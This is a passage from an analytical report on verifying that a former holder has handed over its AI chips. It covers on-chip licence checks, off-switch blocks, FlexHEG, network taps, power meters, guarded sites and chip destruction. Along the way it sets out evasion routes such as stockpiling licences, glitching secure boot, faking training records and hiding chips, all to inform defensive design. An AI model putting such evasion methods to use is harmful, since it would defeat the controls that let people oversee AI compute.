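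It isn't clear how much of that memory is free. Petrie guesses at tens or hundreds of spare bits, which limits the number of licences a chip can record in its lifetime. At one bit per licence, five years of monthly licences would take 60 bits, while five years of three-day licences would take more than 600. Short licences would probably need Petrie's alternative for chips without enough memory, in which the chip generates a random one-time number whenever it needs authorisation. The owner passes this number to the licensor, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The next request has a different number, so the old licence won't work again.

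Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. This would be fast because it reuses chips that owners already have, but chips already in a warehouse would not receive this or any other update.

The update therefore has to reach the chips before their holder has a reason to hide any. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases where the law can't compel it, and asking for an attestation report that confirms the rollback counter has moved. A verifier could collect those reports long before a handover. The chips on the sales list without a report would then form a much shorter list to search for. New chips are easier, because the factory can install the firmware and set the counter before sale.

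### Thousands of locks on one chip

Firmware licensing depends on a small number of checks. Someone with physical access to the chip might get altered firmware past secure boot by disturbing the power supply while the chip checks a signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate locks into the chip to remove this weakness.

Each lock, or security block, has its own random-number generator, signature checker and usage counter. It also does a small job the chip can't work without, such as sending data packets left or right. Every counter starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, and the chip's owner passes it to the licensor, who returns a licence signed for that number. If the signature is valid, the block raises its counter. The counter drops by one with each operation the block allows, and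 at zero the block stops doing its job. If many blocks stopped, the chip would produce nonsense.

Petrie's design requires an attacker to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas in most computer security the attacker has to succeed only once. The blocks hold only the licensor's public key, so an attacker has no secrets to steal from them.

The blocks take up little room. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie estimates that the whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

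The messages are a bigger nuisance. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each renewal. With 10,000 blocks at 16 bytes each, the figure is 160 kilobytes. For 100,000 chips, the total is 16 gigabytes and a billion licences to sign in every round. Ordinary servers could handle this, but Petrie notes that operators of data centres with no outside connection may worry about data leaking out this way. The worry is reasonable, because stolen data is easy to hide in a stream of random numbers.

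Petrie would also mix several kinds of block in each chip, in case one kind has a flaw. One kind uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the licensor, and each licence must include the 50 that the block requests. Every licence therefore reveals part of the secret. With roughly monthly renewals, about half of it would still be unknown after five years, so these blocks could back up a monthly scheme. They could not back up a three-day scheme, because its licences would include more than 30,000 bits over the same period.

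Two features make the design poorly suited to a handover. Petrie's design permanently wires the licensor's public key into the chip, so neither the owner nor an honest custodian can replace it. Either the custodian would have to receive the original private key, or the licensor would have to be a body that everyone already accepted when the factory made the chip. The design is also meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The warehouse has only 1,000, and an attack that is too slow and costly for 10,000 chips might be worthwhile for that smaller number.

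### Rules that the parties can change

A plain licence can only allow a chip to run or make it stop. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would let the parties set conditions on the work a chip does and change them later. Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues developed the proposal for ARIA, a British government research agency.

The design puts the guarantee processor in the same sealed enclosure as the accelerator, which is meant to wipe the keys, and perhaps destroy the chip, if anyone breaks in. In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it. The processor can check a rule locally and send out only a signed statement that the work complied, so the developer doesn't have to show anyone its model. Because the processor monitors the accelerator from outside, the verifier doesn't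 have to trust the accelerator's design. Ansari points out that one processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of embedded off-switch blocks, but an attacker then has to break only one thing.

The guarantee processor installs an update only if enough of the named parties have signed it. Suppose the rules require signatures from three of five parties. When an update arrives, the processor computes its hash and goes through the signatures. It skips any signer who isn't on the list or whose signature it has already counted, and checks each remaining signature against that party's public key. It installs the update once it has counted three valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne would let the parties require more signatures for a change to the whole system than for a small adjustment, such as raising a limit within an agreed range.

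An update can also change the list of signers, which is the design's most useful feature for a handover. The existing signers could sign one last update that removes the former holder and adds the custodian. The former holder's signature would then no longer count.

A former holder could choose not to install that update on the hidden chips, so a licence has to enforce the rules. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, and the guarantee processor stops the accelerator if the chip's rules are older than that or if it has run too long without a new licence. With three-month licences, a chip could keep using old rules for up to three months.

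FlexHEG could also help rivals who don't want to move first. An owner could commit its chips to a rule that even the owner couldn't lift for a fixed period, and the chips could prove this to others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes parties taking turns, each binding some of its devices per round. The American company in the example might bind 10,000 chips to accept only work that the custodian had signed, then wait for China to do the same before binding the next 10,000.

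The same report suggests a "baseline ruleset" for chips whose licences run out. They would fall back to small, harmless work instead of stopping completely, which would limit the licensor's power over honest owners. But hidden chips could also keep working. If the baseline allowed clusters of 16, the warehouse could run 62 of them indefinitely, and each could do 10^24 operations in about two years. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could fix a security hole in the baseline rules without users' cooperation.

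### Limits on operations, links and speed

Some versions cap operations rather than running time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences as budgets of operations, which a chip can enforce without a network connection. Such a licence is easy to compare with a legal threshold, but it requires the chips to count operations accurately when thousands of them share one job.

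In Petrie and Aarne's method, each guarantee processor has a log of how many operations every chip has contributed, and the log travels with the data. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries for A and B, A gets the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they already exchange.

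An operator could stop training at the limit, export the partly trained model and bring it back as "data" for a new run. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose either having an auditor check where outside data came from or delaying its use. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and at least 30 months.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) adds a fixed ceiling in the hardware that no licence can exceed. This would limit what a single mistaken or forged licence could unlock, but someone with the signing key could still issue one licence after another.

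Limits on the links between chips target the clusters that large training runs need. In the flexHEG design, guarantee processors encrypt the data they send and share the keys only with approved partners, so a chip outside the approved group can't read it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that exporters could sell chips with limited networking to countries that can't buy the normal kind. If the chips in the warehouse could communicate only within servers of eight, the former holder would have 125 small computers instead of one large one.

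That would be a real handicap, but it wouldn't cap the total amount of computation. Together, the 125 servers could still do 10^18 operations a second, and the former holder could train separate specialist models and combine them afterwards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges this problem, but predicts that the combined system would be weaker than one large model. A limit on links is best used to supplement a licence.

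Slowing a chip is gentler than stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 with reduced access to various parts of its memory system. Reducing some of these to an eighth lowered performance by up to 80 per cent on calculations typical of running a language model. But shrinking the L2 cache, a shared store of data, badly slowed the stage in which a model reads a prompt and had almost no effect on the stage in which it writes the answer. The simulations didn't cover training.

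Slowing hidden chips is a poor substitute for stopping them. At a fifth of normal speed, the 1,000 chips in the warehouse would still do 2 × 10^17 operations a second. They would pass a total of 10^24 operations in 58 days and keep running.

### How much a hidden stock can still do

When a chip has to stop, the verifier can put a number on the worst case without finding it:

> operations left ≤ hidden chips × operations per second × seconds of unexpired licence

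One thousand chips, each running 10^15 operations a second, can do at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations on a 30-day licence (2.6 million seconds) and 2.6 × 10^23 on a three-day licence. MIRI's strict threshold of 10^24 is between these two limits. Without licences, the same chips could do 3.2 × 10^25 operations every year.

| Hidden chips | 30-day licence | 10-day licence | 3-day licence | 1-day licence |
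|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 8.6 × 10^21 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^22 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^23 |

To keep 1,000 chips under 10^24 operations, the licence can last at most 11.6 days. A cautious verifier would set a shorter licence, because chips are faster at some kinds of arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's speed with 8-bit whole numbers as 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, and at that speed every figure in the table nearly doubles.

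The table is too pessimistic in another respect. Its figures apply only if every hidden chip renewed its licence just before it vanished and then kept running. Under both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its loaded allowance when it loses power. If the former holder unplugged the chips to move them to a warehouse, they would have only the unused licences in their memory, if any, and those wouldn't work if the design used one-time numbers. The chips would keep their full allowance only if they never lost power, as in a secret data centre that was already running.

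The limit depends on every hidden chip having the feature. Chips without it have no ceiling except time, so they need a term of their own:

> operations left ≤ (licensed chips × rate × licence time) + (unlicensed chips × rate × time since the handover)

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 hidden accelerators are older chips that never had a licence check. In a year those 50 can do 1.6 × 10^24 operations, more than six times as many as the other 950 could do before their three-day licences ran out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips without these features will stay in service long after new ones have them, so such a mix will be usual for years.

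The formula also assumes that nobody has broken the locks. If the former holder breaks a chip's lock, that chip should be counted with the unlicensed ones, so breaking 50 locks has the same effect as hiding 50 older chips. It is hard to say whether a state could tamper with the locks unnoticed.

The remaining danger is that the former holder could stockpile licences, which Petrie's firmware design allows because its licences don't expire. If the holder obtained monthly licences for the 1,000 chips for a year but left the chips switched off, it would have 12 unused licences for each chip. Together these would allow 3.1 × 10^25 operations, three times the European threshold. Petrie would require an attestation report showing that a chip has used its previous licence before it gets another. Expiry dates or one-time numbers would be cleaner. With one-time numbers, the owner can't collect licences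 in advance because the chip hasn't yet generated the numbers they must match.

### The price of short licences

A one-day licence looks best in the table, but the custodian's 100,000 legitimate chips need the same licences, and a short licence leaves little time to fix any problem with renewal.

If the licensing service failed for a week, chips that had just renewed a 30-day licence would keep running. With three-day licences, even chips that had renewed just before the failure would stand idle for four days. The custodian would lose 9.6 million chip-hours, which is 13 per cent of a month's output or about 1 per cent of a year's. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators would tolerate a loss of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary conditions, so one such failure a year might be bearable, but several would not be.

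A power cut wipes the loaded allowance from every chip in the building, so all 100,000 need new licences at once, quite possibly while the network is also down. The custodian could keep spare licences on the chips, as Petrie recommends in a firmware design, but a cheat would stockpile them.

Licences can be delivered without the internet. Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying storage devices by hand, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a connection that physically allows data to travel only one way. Licences could then enter a secure site, but nothing could leave along the same path. This works for licences with simple serial numbers. Licences with one-time numbers, which best prevent stockpiling, also need an outgoing channel because each chip has to send something out before it can get a licence back.

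The licensor, even a neutral one, could also cut the custodian off on purpose. The shorter the licence, the sooner a dispute can lead to a shutdown. The custodian has a month to negotiate under a 30-day licence but only three days under a three-day one. Requiring several parties to sign makes a stolen key less useful but gives each of them a veto. To guard against lost or stolen keys, Petrie recommends backups in several places and different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys would also help with deliberate shutdowns because, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches*, a broader shutdown may do more damage to everything else. Some people object to building any such switch into a chip, whoever controls it.

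The length of the licence could vary, and FlexHEG already allows for adjustable intervals. The risk from hidden chips depends on how much time was left on their licences when they disappeared, so the parties could use three-day licences before and during the transfer, when chips are most likely to go missing. These would have to start early enough for any longer licences to run out before the handover. Once inspectors had counted the accelerators into a guarded hall, the licensor could move to 30-day licences. Chips stolen from the hall after that could run for up to a month, but guards and inspectors would be watching it by then.

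### What engineers have built so far

The H100 already has much of what Petrie's firmware design needs, but this does not amount to a working licence system. Ansari's April 2026 review classed hardware-enforced licensing and off-switches as "requires R&D", its category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. In July, Ma and Forzani cited a similar assessment that enforcement designs were still mostly policy proposals, and their own contribution ran only in a simulator.

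FlexHEG has got a little further. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set a target of the end of 2025 for chips that could back such guarantees. Petrie and Aarne reported in 2025 that a prototype existed. It measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which is useful for monitoring, but it is far from a processor that sits in the accelerator's path and blocks forbidden work. They thought a version for leading accelerators would take an outside research effort costing $10 million to $100 million, including 10 to 40 person-years just to design the guarantee processor. They hoped to see the system in large data centres by 2027.

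Companies and legislators have taken up a different kind of kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues describe recent American proposals to require a way of interrupting AI systems during an emergency. Some would let officials order a shutdown. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, September 2026) reports that Nvidia's Sentry can quarantine AI agents within milliseconds if they cross security boundaries. Sentry is aimed at software that misbehaves on its owner's machines, whereas the problem in a handover is that the wrong party is running the software, which may behave perfectly.

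Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to their leading designs, and that the previous generation would stay useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers started soon, chips without the hardware would therefore remain useful for roughly four to eight years after work began. If a holder gave up its chips during that time, many of them would have no lock.

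## The case for outside devices and guarded sites, especially for older chips

Many chips will have no lock for years, so some researchers propose a proof that doesn't depend on trusting the chips. Inspectors would attach their own instruments to the servers and put the servers behind guarded doors. This works even on an accelerator with no security features, and millions of accelerators are already in service. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and its sales have grown quickly since.

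New chips might not remove the need for outside instruments, because rivals may never trust each other's processors. A Chinese verifier has little reason to believe a report from a chip that an American company designed, and an American verifier has as little reason to believe one from a Huawei chip. Harack and colleagues point out that makers guard their designs closely, and that nobody can fully check a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A meter or a network recorder can be far simpler, and the same researchers suggest that rivals could make such devices together in factories that use older processes. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides approve one open design, scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

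Building the controls into the chip also means that security competes with other goals, since buyers pay for speed and a maker that improves a chip's security may have to slow the chip down or delay its release. Flaws are also hard to correct. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. New firmware can fix some flaws, but not those in the circuits or in startup code made permanent at the factory. Correcting a flaw in an accelerator may therefore require replacing the whole accelerator, whereas a verifier that finds a flaw in a separate meter can replace just the meter.

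### Features by generation

A chip counts as old here if it lacks the features a given proof needs, so its model matters more than its age. Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020, one generation before the Hopper-based H100, and predates the attestation system a verifier would use on an H100. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. Key revocation makes a chip reject a key it previously accepted. Blackwell adds encrypted links among up to eight GPUs.

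Less is clear about accelerators from other makers. Baker and colleagues name Google and Huawei among the designers that have implemented or announced some version of confidential computing. But that doesn't show which generations of Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips have it, or whether a former holder's chips could sign the reports a verifier wants.

| Chip | Known security features | What this means in a handover |
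|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Predates Nvidia's Hopper attestation system | Inspectors have to identify and watch it from outside |
| Nvidia H100 | Secure boot, rollback protection, key revocation, attestation | It can report its identity and firmware |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Attestation, plus encrypted links among up to eight GPUs | It can do the same, but outside devices can't read those links without keys |
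| Google TPU | Google has implemented or announced a form of confidential computing | The verifier must check each model, and Google may be both maker and former holder |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei has implemented or announced a form of confidential computing | The verifier must check each model, and a rival of China may distrust the design |

None of these chips has a working licence check. If a fifth of the 100,000 chips in the running example were A100s, the custodian could collect attestation reports from at most 80,000 and would need another way to show that it controlled the rest.

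### What new firmware can add

A firmware update is the cheapest way to improve an old chip, because the maker writes it once and owners can install it on every chip of that model. Petrie designed the licence check to be installed through such an update. If the chip has several clocks, the firmware could compare them and cancel the rest of a licence when their times differ, which would make it harder to cheat by tampering with one clock. Baker and colleagues note that owners can turn off secure boot on many chips, and that an update could probably remove this option, although makers who tried this have left exploitable holes.

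A software update can't add the hardware needed to protect a private key. It can generate a key on any chip, but if the key sits in ordinary memory, the owner can copy it to another machine. The maker would also find it hard to certify the new key, since it couldn't tell over a network which board had sent the request. The custodian could supervise certification for the chips in its halls, but that wouldn't stop the owner from copying the keys.

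Protected memory is just as hard to replace. If a chip kept its list of used licences in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory, use a licence, then restore the copy, and the chip would accept the licence again. Signing the list wouldn't help, because the old copy would also have a valid signature. Such a chip would need licences with one-time numbers instead.

Firmware also leaves the chip open to physical attack. Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips, but the warehouse holds only 1,000. A careless maker could also undo the whole scheme by signing a faulty release, because every chip whose rollback counter still allowed that release could keep using it indefinitely.

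Updates are therefore worth installing on H100s that the custodian already holds. A chip with no protected memory gains much less from them.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort checks on AI compute into six layers. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices: network taps, and analog sensors that measure physical quantities such as electric power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

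They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could answer every question in an inspection without help from other layers. They list four questions: whether the declared work took place as described, whether it obeyed the rules, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether there are any unknown data centres. After a complete handover, the custodian may run whatever it likes, so the rules matter less. Undeclared work in a known data centre would undermine the claim of control, and an unknown data centre would make the claim of completeness false.

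Extra layers help most where detection is weakest. Take the earlier case of a verifier with a 95 per cent chance of catching a false control claim and a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden warehouse. Suppose interviews have a 30 per cent chance of exposing either, and fail independently of the other methods. If the verifier asks staff only about control, its chance of catching a false control claim rises to 96.5 per cent, and a cheat will still choose the warehouse. If it asks about the warehouse instead, its chance of finding it rises from 20 to 44 per cent.

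Employees may know a lot about missing chips. Under the whistleblower scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, a company would regularly send employees to an office that the verifier had secured, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informer. There, they would check the company's declarations against what they knew. If a declaration listed 100,000 accelerators, a purchasing clerk who remembered paying for 101,000 could quickly report the discrepancy.

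Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But 1,000 accelerators fit in 125 servers, which a few trusted technicians could maintain. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with much at stake can employ only loyal people or keep witnesses away from inspectors. A system for gathering evidence from staff is quick to set up, but its reliability is hard to estimate.

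### Tapping the network

A network tap copies some of the traffic that passes through a cable or switch. In the scheme Baker and colleagues sketch, taps record random samples of the data moving between accelerators, including kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU what to calculate. The samples go to a secure computer that both sides have checked. There the verifier re-runs some kernels to confirm that the chip's instructions work as the maker says, and compares the recorded traffic with the jobs the operator declared.

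Nobody has yet worked out how to make that last comparison. The verifier would have to predict the traffic from the declared program or infer the program from the traffic. An operator who wanted to hide a job would try to make both difficult.

A tap would reveal the most if it sat between GPUs, or between a GPU and its memory. Those links carry around a terabyte a second. Nvidia's GPU links are also proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the chip, so adding a tap would mean redesigning the hardware. Links between servers are easier to tap because they carry less data, about 100 gigabytes a second, and use more standard equipment, but a tap there misses everything that stays inside a server. Even at that rate, a full recording would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only a small sample.

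Blackwell's confidential mode encrypts traffic between GPUs, which protects the custodian's work from the former holder but also hides it from a rival's taps. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing the encryption keys only inside closely supervised machines. Alternatively, the operator could turn on confidential mode only for occasional tests on a few chips.

Verifying a handover requires less from a network tap than verifying a treaty on training does. The main concern is whether the former holder can still send commands, and any commands from its offices have to enter the building through an outside connection. A tap on those connections would handle much less data than one between GPUs, and it could catch the company's engineers using their old remote-management account. It would miss a program that the engineers had left running inside the building.

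The same cables can restrict what a cluster does. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. A model's written answers contain far less data than chips exchange during training, so the pods could serve users but could hardly train a large model together. In one example, the links between pods carry 125 kilobytes a second. Training across pods would require them to pass on 5,000 16-bit numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), which limits training to 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression and other techniques made this a hundred times faster, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Meta's Llama.

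This method needs only network equipment, cameras and inspections, so it works on an A100 as well as on a newer chip. It could be useful while chips wait in the former holder's building, if the parties agree that the chips may serve existing customers but not train new models. The slow links might also prevent the pods from generating images or video. The pods could still produce large amounts of synthetic text for training a model elsewhere.

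### Measuring electricity

Old chips can't calculate without electricity, so power meters can help audit them, but the same power can support very different amounts of useful work. Baker and colleagues report that chips use from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their theoretical capacity, depending on the job and how well engineers have written its code. They describe several ways to check declared work against physical measurements, each with its own margin of error.

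In the simplest method, the meters show only which chips were running and for how long. The verifier then works out how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken:

> chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × expected utilisation)

Suppose the operator declares a job of 10^24 operations. A chip with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second can do 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. If the verifier expects 40 per cent utilisation, the job should take about 694,000 chip-hours. But if the operator reaches 50 per cent, it needs only 556,000. That leaves 139,000 chip-hours for hidden work, enough for 2.5 × 10^23 operations at the same utilisation. The verifier could assume 50 per cent to be safe, but then an honest operator that managed only 40 per cent would have 139,000 chip-hours it couldn't explain.

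A more direct method multiplies the power a chip draws by the number of operations it gets from each unit of energy. This efficiency changes with the type of calculation, the clock speed, the cooling and the weather. Baker and colleagues mention that the throughput of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 1 per cent is 1,000 chips, so normal daily variation could be about as large as the diversion the verifier is trying to find.

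The verifier could also learn what an approved job looks like. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors see the code for a short time while they record the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards, inspectors would lose access to the code and check only that the measurements stayed close to the recorded pattern. To disguise a different job, an operator would have to match that pattern closely. Scher and Thiergart think that without such a recording, an operator could often disguise training as ordinary use by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20 per cent, which a state could easily tolerate.

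Meters are much better at showing that chips are off, because the verifier only has to distinguish no power use from some. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, so the 100,000 chips in the example would need about 120 megawatts if they were running, too much to hide in an adjustment for the weather. The former holder could therefore switch off its older chips on an agreed day and leave them under metered, inspected power connections until the custodian collected them. Inspectors would need to look for hidden cables and backup generators, but they wouldn't need any data from the chips.

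### A small cluster that both sides trust

Re-running samples of declared work requires a computer that neither side can rig. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters", in which the verifier supplies, guards and runs the machines while the operator controls the room around them. The operator searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, so that its models can go in but only a short result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", can come out. Harack and colleagues describe a larger version, a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together.

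An operator could still try to prepare false records that pass the test. For example, it could submit a "training" program that does no training and instead copies finished model weights (the numbers that make up a model) from a file labelled as data. Re-running the program would give exactly the declared result. The verifier can make this harder by requiring the program to have the usual structure of a training program and by choosing the starting weights and data order at random. But the verifier cannot shuffle in advance data that the model generates as it trains. Baker and colleagues describe the known defences as rules of thumb, with no proof that they would stop a new attack.

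With the cluster, the verifier again has to decide which chipmaker to trust. To reproduce the operator's results and timings, it may want the same model of accelerator, and the maker might have built a back door into it. The verifier could ask the operator to convert its code for different chips. It could also emulate the suspect chip in software on a trusted machine, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much, so it would work only for tiny samples.

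Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order" and estimate that partial re-running is one to five years away. In a handover, such a facility matters only if a rival state suspects the custodian of secretly working for the former holder.

### Fitting new boxes to old servers

Engineers could also give older chips some of the features they lack, such as a private key. A guarantee processor can be separate from the accelerator, so a workshop could seal one that holds a key into a tamper-proof box with an existing chip or server.

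Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a retrofit would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. They put the total lead time at one to three years, compared with two to five for new chips with stronger security, including the time for the new chips to replace most of the old ones. The retrofit is faster because the added processor can be slow and simple. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about outside devices in general and think a focused effort might deploy some within several months. That is more plausible for a narrow device such as a network recorder than for a sealed box that has to survive attack by a state.

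An outside device can't easily intercept some data, such as traffic between an accelerator and memory in the same package, so it would have to infer some of what the chip was doing. Baker and colleagues note that precise checks might need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices, although one per rack would be enough if the verifier accepted wider margins of error.

In most settings, the harder problem is finding old chips before anything can be fitted to them. A handover solves this for the chips that arrive, because all 100,000 accelerators would be in the custodian's halls, in about 12,500 servers of eight. If ten crews could each refit 20 servers a day, they would finish in about nine weeks, but they would not have refitted the servers in the warehouse.

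### Gathering chips in guarded sites

The custodian can start guarding chips long before anyone has perfected a tap or a sealed box. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could count chips in known data centres within a year, and joint control of the gates would take less than two years. The United States and the Soviet Union posted inspectors at the gates of each other's missile factories under arms-control treaties, and checking servers at a gate works much the same way. Cameras inside the building would show whether anyone removed, added or opened a machine.

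Inspectors are also less of a threat to secrets here than they were around missiles. Harack and colleagues point out that a person walking through a data centre can see the layout, the machines and the cables, but not the models. There would be too few inspectors to keep re-examining millions of chips, so Harack and colleagues would have them check everything once at the start, then machines that have been out for repair and a few others at random.

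Guarded sites suit older chips because the inspectors don't need the chips to identify themselves. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter as an old-fashioned substitute for a private key. An inspector glues a patch to the board and photographs it. The flakes settle in a pattern that nobody can easily copy, so a later photograph shows whether the board is the same one. The patch can't show what happened to the board before the inspector arrived.

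Some precautions come from nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the plans and visiting the building during construction to make sure that it has no hidden rooms. Like Harack and colleagues, they would also use cameras or other monitoring between visits. States could make this easier by keeping AI data centres away from military bases, where they would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

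Physical control works especially well against remote operation. If the custodian cuts every outside connection except one that it monitors, a stolen password would be little use to the former holder. Even if the chips ran old firmware, only people in the building could control them. But malicious firmware could contain a timer that stopped the chips on a certain date without any outside message, which would give the former holder a veto over their use that guards couldn't prevent.

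Guarding a site also provides no evidence about chips that were never brought there. By the earlier estimate, the 1,000 accelerators in the warehouse need about 1.2 megawatts, as much electricity as roughly 1,100 American homes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so the former holder could put the chips in a small part of an ordinary one. For this reason, they would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings.

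### Replacing or destroying older chips

A verifier that can't trust a chip or watch it well enough can ask for its removal. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the 100,000 chips in the example would cost $3 billion. A state might pay this for an agreement it cared about, but the purchase would be a poor bargain if researchers then found a flaw in the replacements that couldn't be fixed.

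Destruction gives much stronger evidence, because a crushed chip doesn't need firmware attestation, checks on who holds its keys, or ten years of guarding. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's compliance. Accelerators are easier to fake than missiles, so inspectors would have to see each board run a demanding test before it was crushed in front of them. Otherwise the former holder could scrap broken boards and dummies and keep the working ones.

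The custodian cannot use chips it destroys. If the handover is meant to put the compute to work for many countries, it would make sense to destroy only the chip models that are hardest to monitor. If it is meant to reduce total compute, destruction is simpler than any of the devices above. In either case, destruction proves something only about the chips that inspectors saw.

### How quickly older chips become a small share

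Another option is to wait. If every new accelerator has the necessary features from some date onwards, the older ones will make up a smaller and smaller share of the total. Suppose the total installed compute grows by a factor of g each year and no older chips leave service. After t years, the older share is:

> older share = 1 ÷ g^t

The growth rate matters a great deal. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about 0.5 million H100s in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024, at least a threefold rise. But sales of a new product usually grow faster than the whole market, and shipments are not the same as installed compute, so the table uses annual doubling and tripling as illustrations.

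| Years after all new chips have the feature | Older share if compute doubles each year | Older share if compute triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 11% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 1.2% |

The share falls quickly, but the older chips' total capacity shrinks only when chips fail or owners scrap them. If 10 per cent of the 1,000 chips in the warehouse failed each year, 656 would still work after four years. Better training methods could more than make up for the loss. On the trend mentioned at the start, the number of operations needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, so 656 chips in four years' time could achieve as much as about 53,000 could today.

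Whether the share of total compute or the absolute amount matters more depends on what the verifier fears. A rival that worries about falling behind can be reassured by the share, because 1,000 old chips make up less and less of the total as others add new ones. Someone who worries that a certain model would be dangerous in anybody's hands should look at the absolute amount.

New chips with the feature are also some way off. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to deploy widely. Makers would keep selling chips without it during development. If total compute doubled each year, the compute in chips without the feature would grow to 2.8 times its present level in 18 months and to 16 times in 4 years. After 4 more years of doubling, with the feature in every new chip, the older chips would hold only about 6 per cent of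 total compute. But if development had taken 4 years, that share would still be 16 times all the AI compute in service today.

This is the strongest practical argument for working on outside devices and guarded sites now. On Scher and Thiergart's figures, a retrofit could be ready in one to three years, and inspectors could begin counting chips sooner than that. As the custodian adds newer chips, it would also lose a smaller share of its compute by destroying the older ones. If older chips provide half of its compute, scrapping them would be ruinous, but once its total compute had doubled every year for three years, it would lose only a sixteenth.

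### What the chips can add inside a guarded site

Once the custodian holds the chips at its site, verification depends much less on the chips' own reports. The guards prevent theft, the monitored connection blocks remote commands, and the meters show which machines are running. These measures may provide the only evidence available for an A100.

For an H100 or a newer chip, attestation adds evidence of the chip's identity and firmware, which guards and cameras cannot observe. The former holder might have installed altered firmware years before the handover, and outside instruments could fail to detect it until it caused unusual behavior.

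On-chip records would also make outside checks more precise. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could securely log some intermediate results of a job, which the trusted cluster would have to reproduce. An operator would find it harder to fake a history that matched both the logs and the power readings. Harack and colleagues would similarly run on-chip and network-based checks side by side, because the two depend on different roots of trust.

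Signed reports are more useful to a distant rival than to the custodian, because the rival could receive them every day between inspectors' visits. If the list of chips suddenly changed, the inspectors would have a reason to come back early.

Guards and meters can't affect the 1,000 chips in the warehouse, but chip identities could help a verifier work out which chips are missing, and a licence check could stop those chips from running.

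## The case against building such controls into chips

A licence check is useful against hidden accelerators because it lets someone stop a chip without finding it. Opponents, including Nvidia and the Chinese government, object to that ability. Most of them were arguing about American export rules, so not all of their objections apply to a handover.

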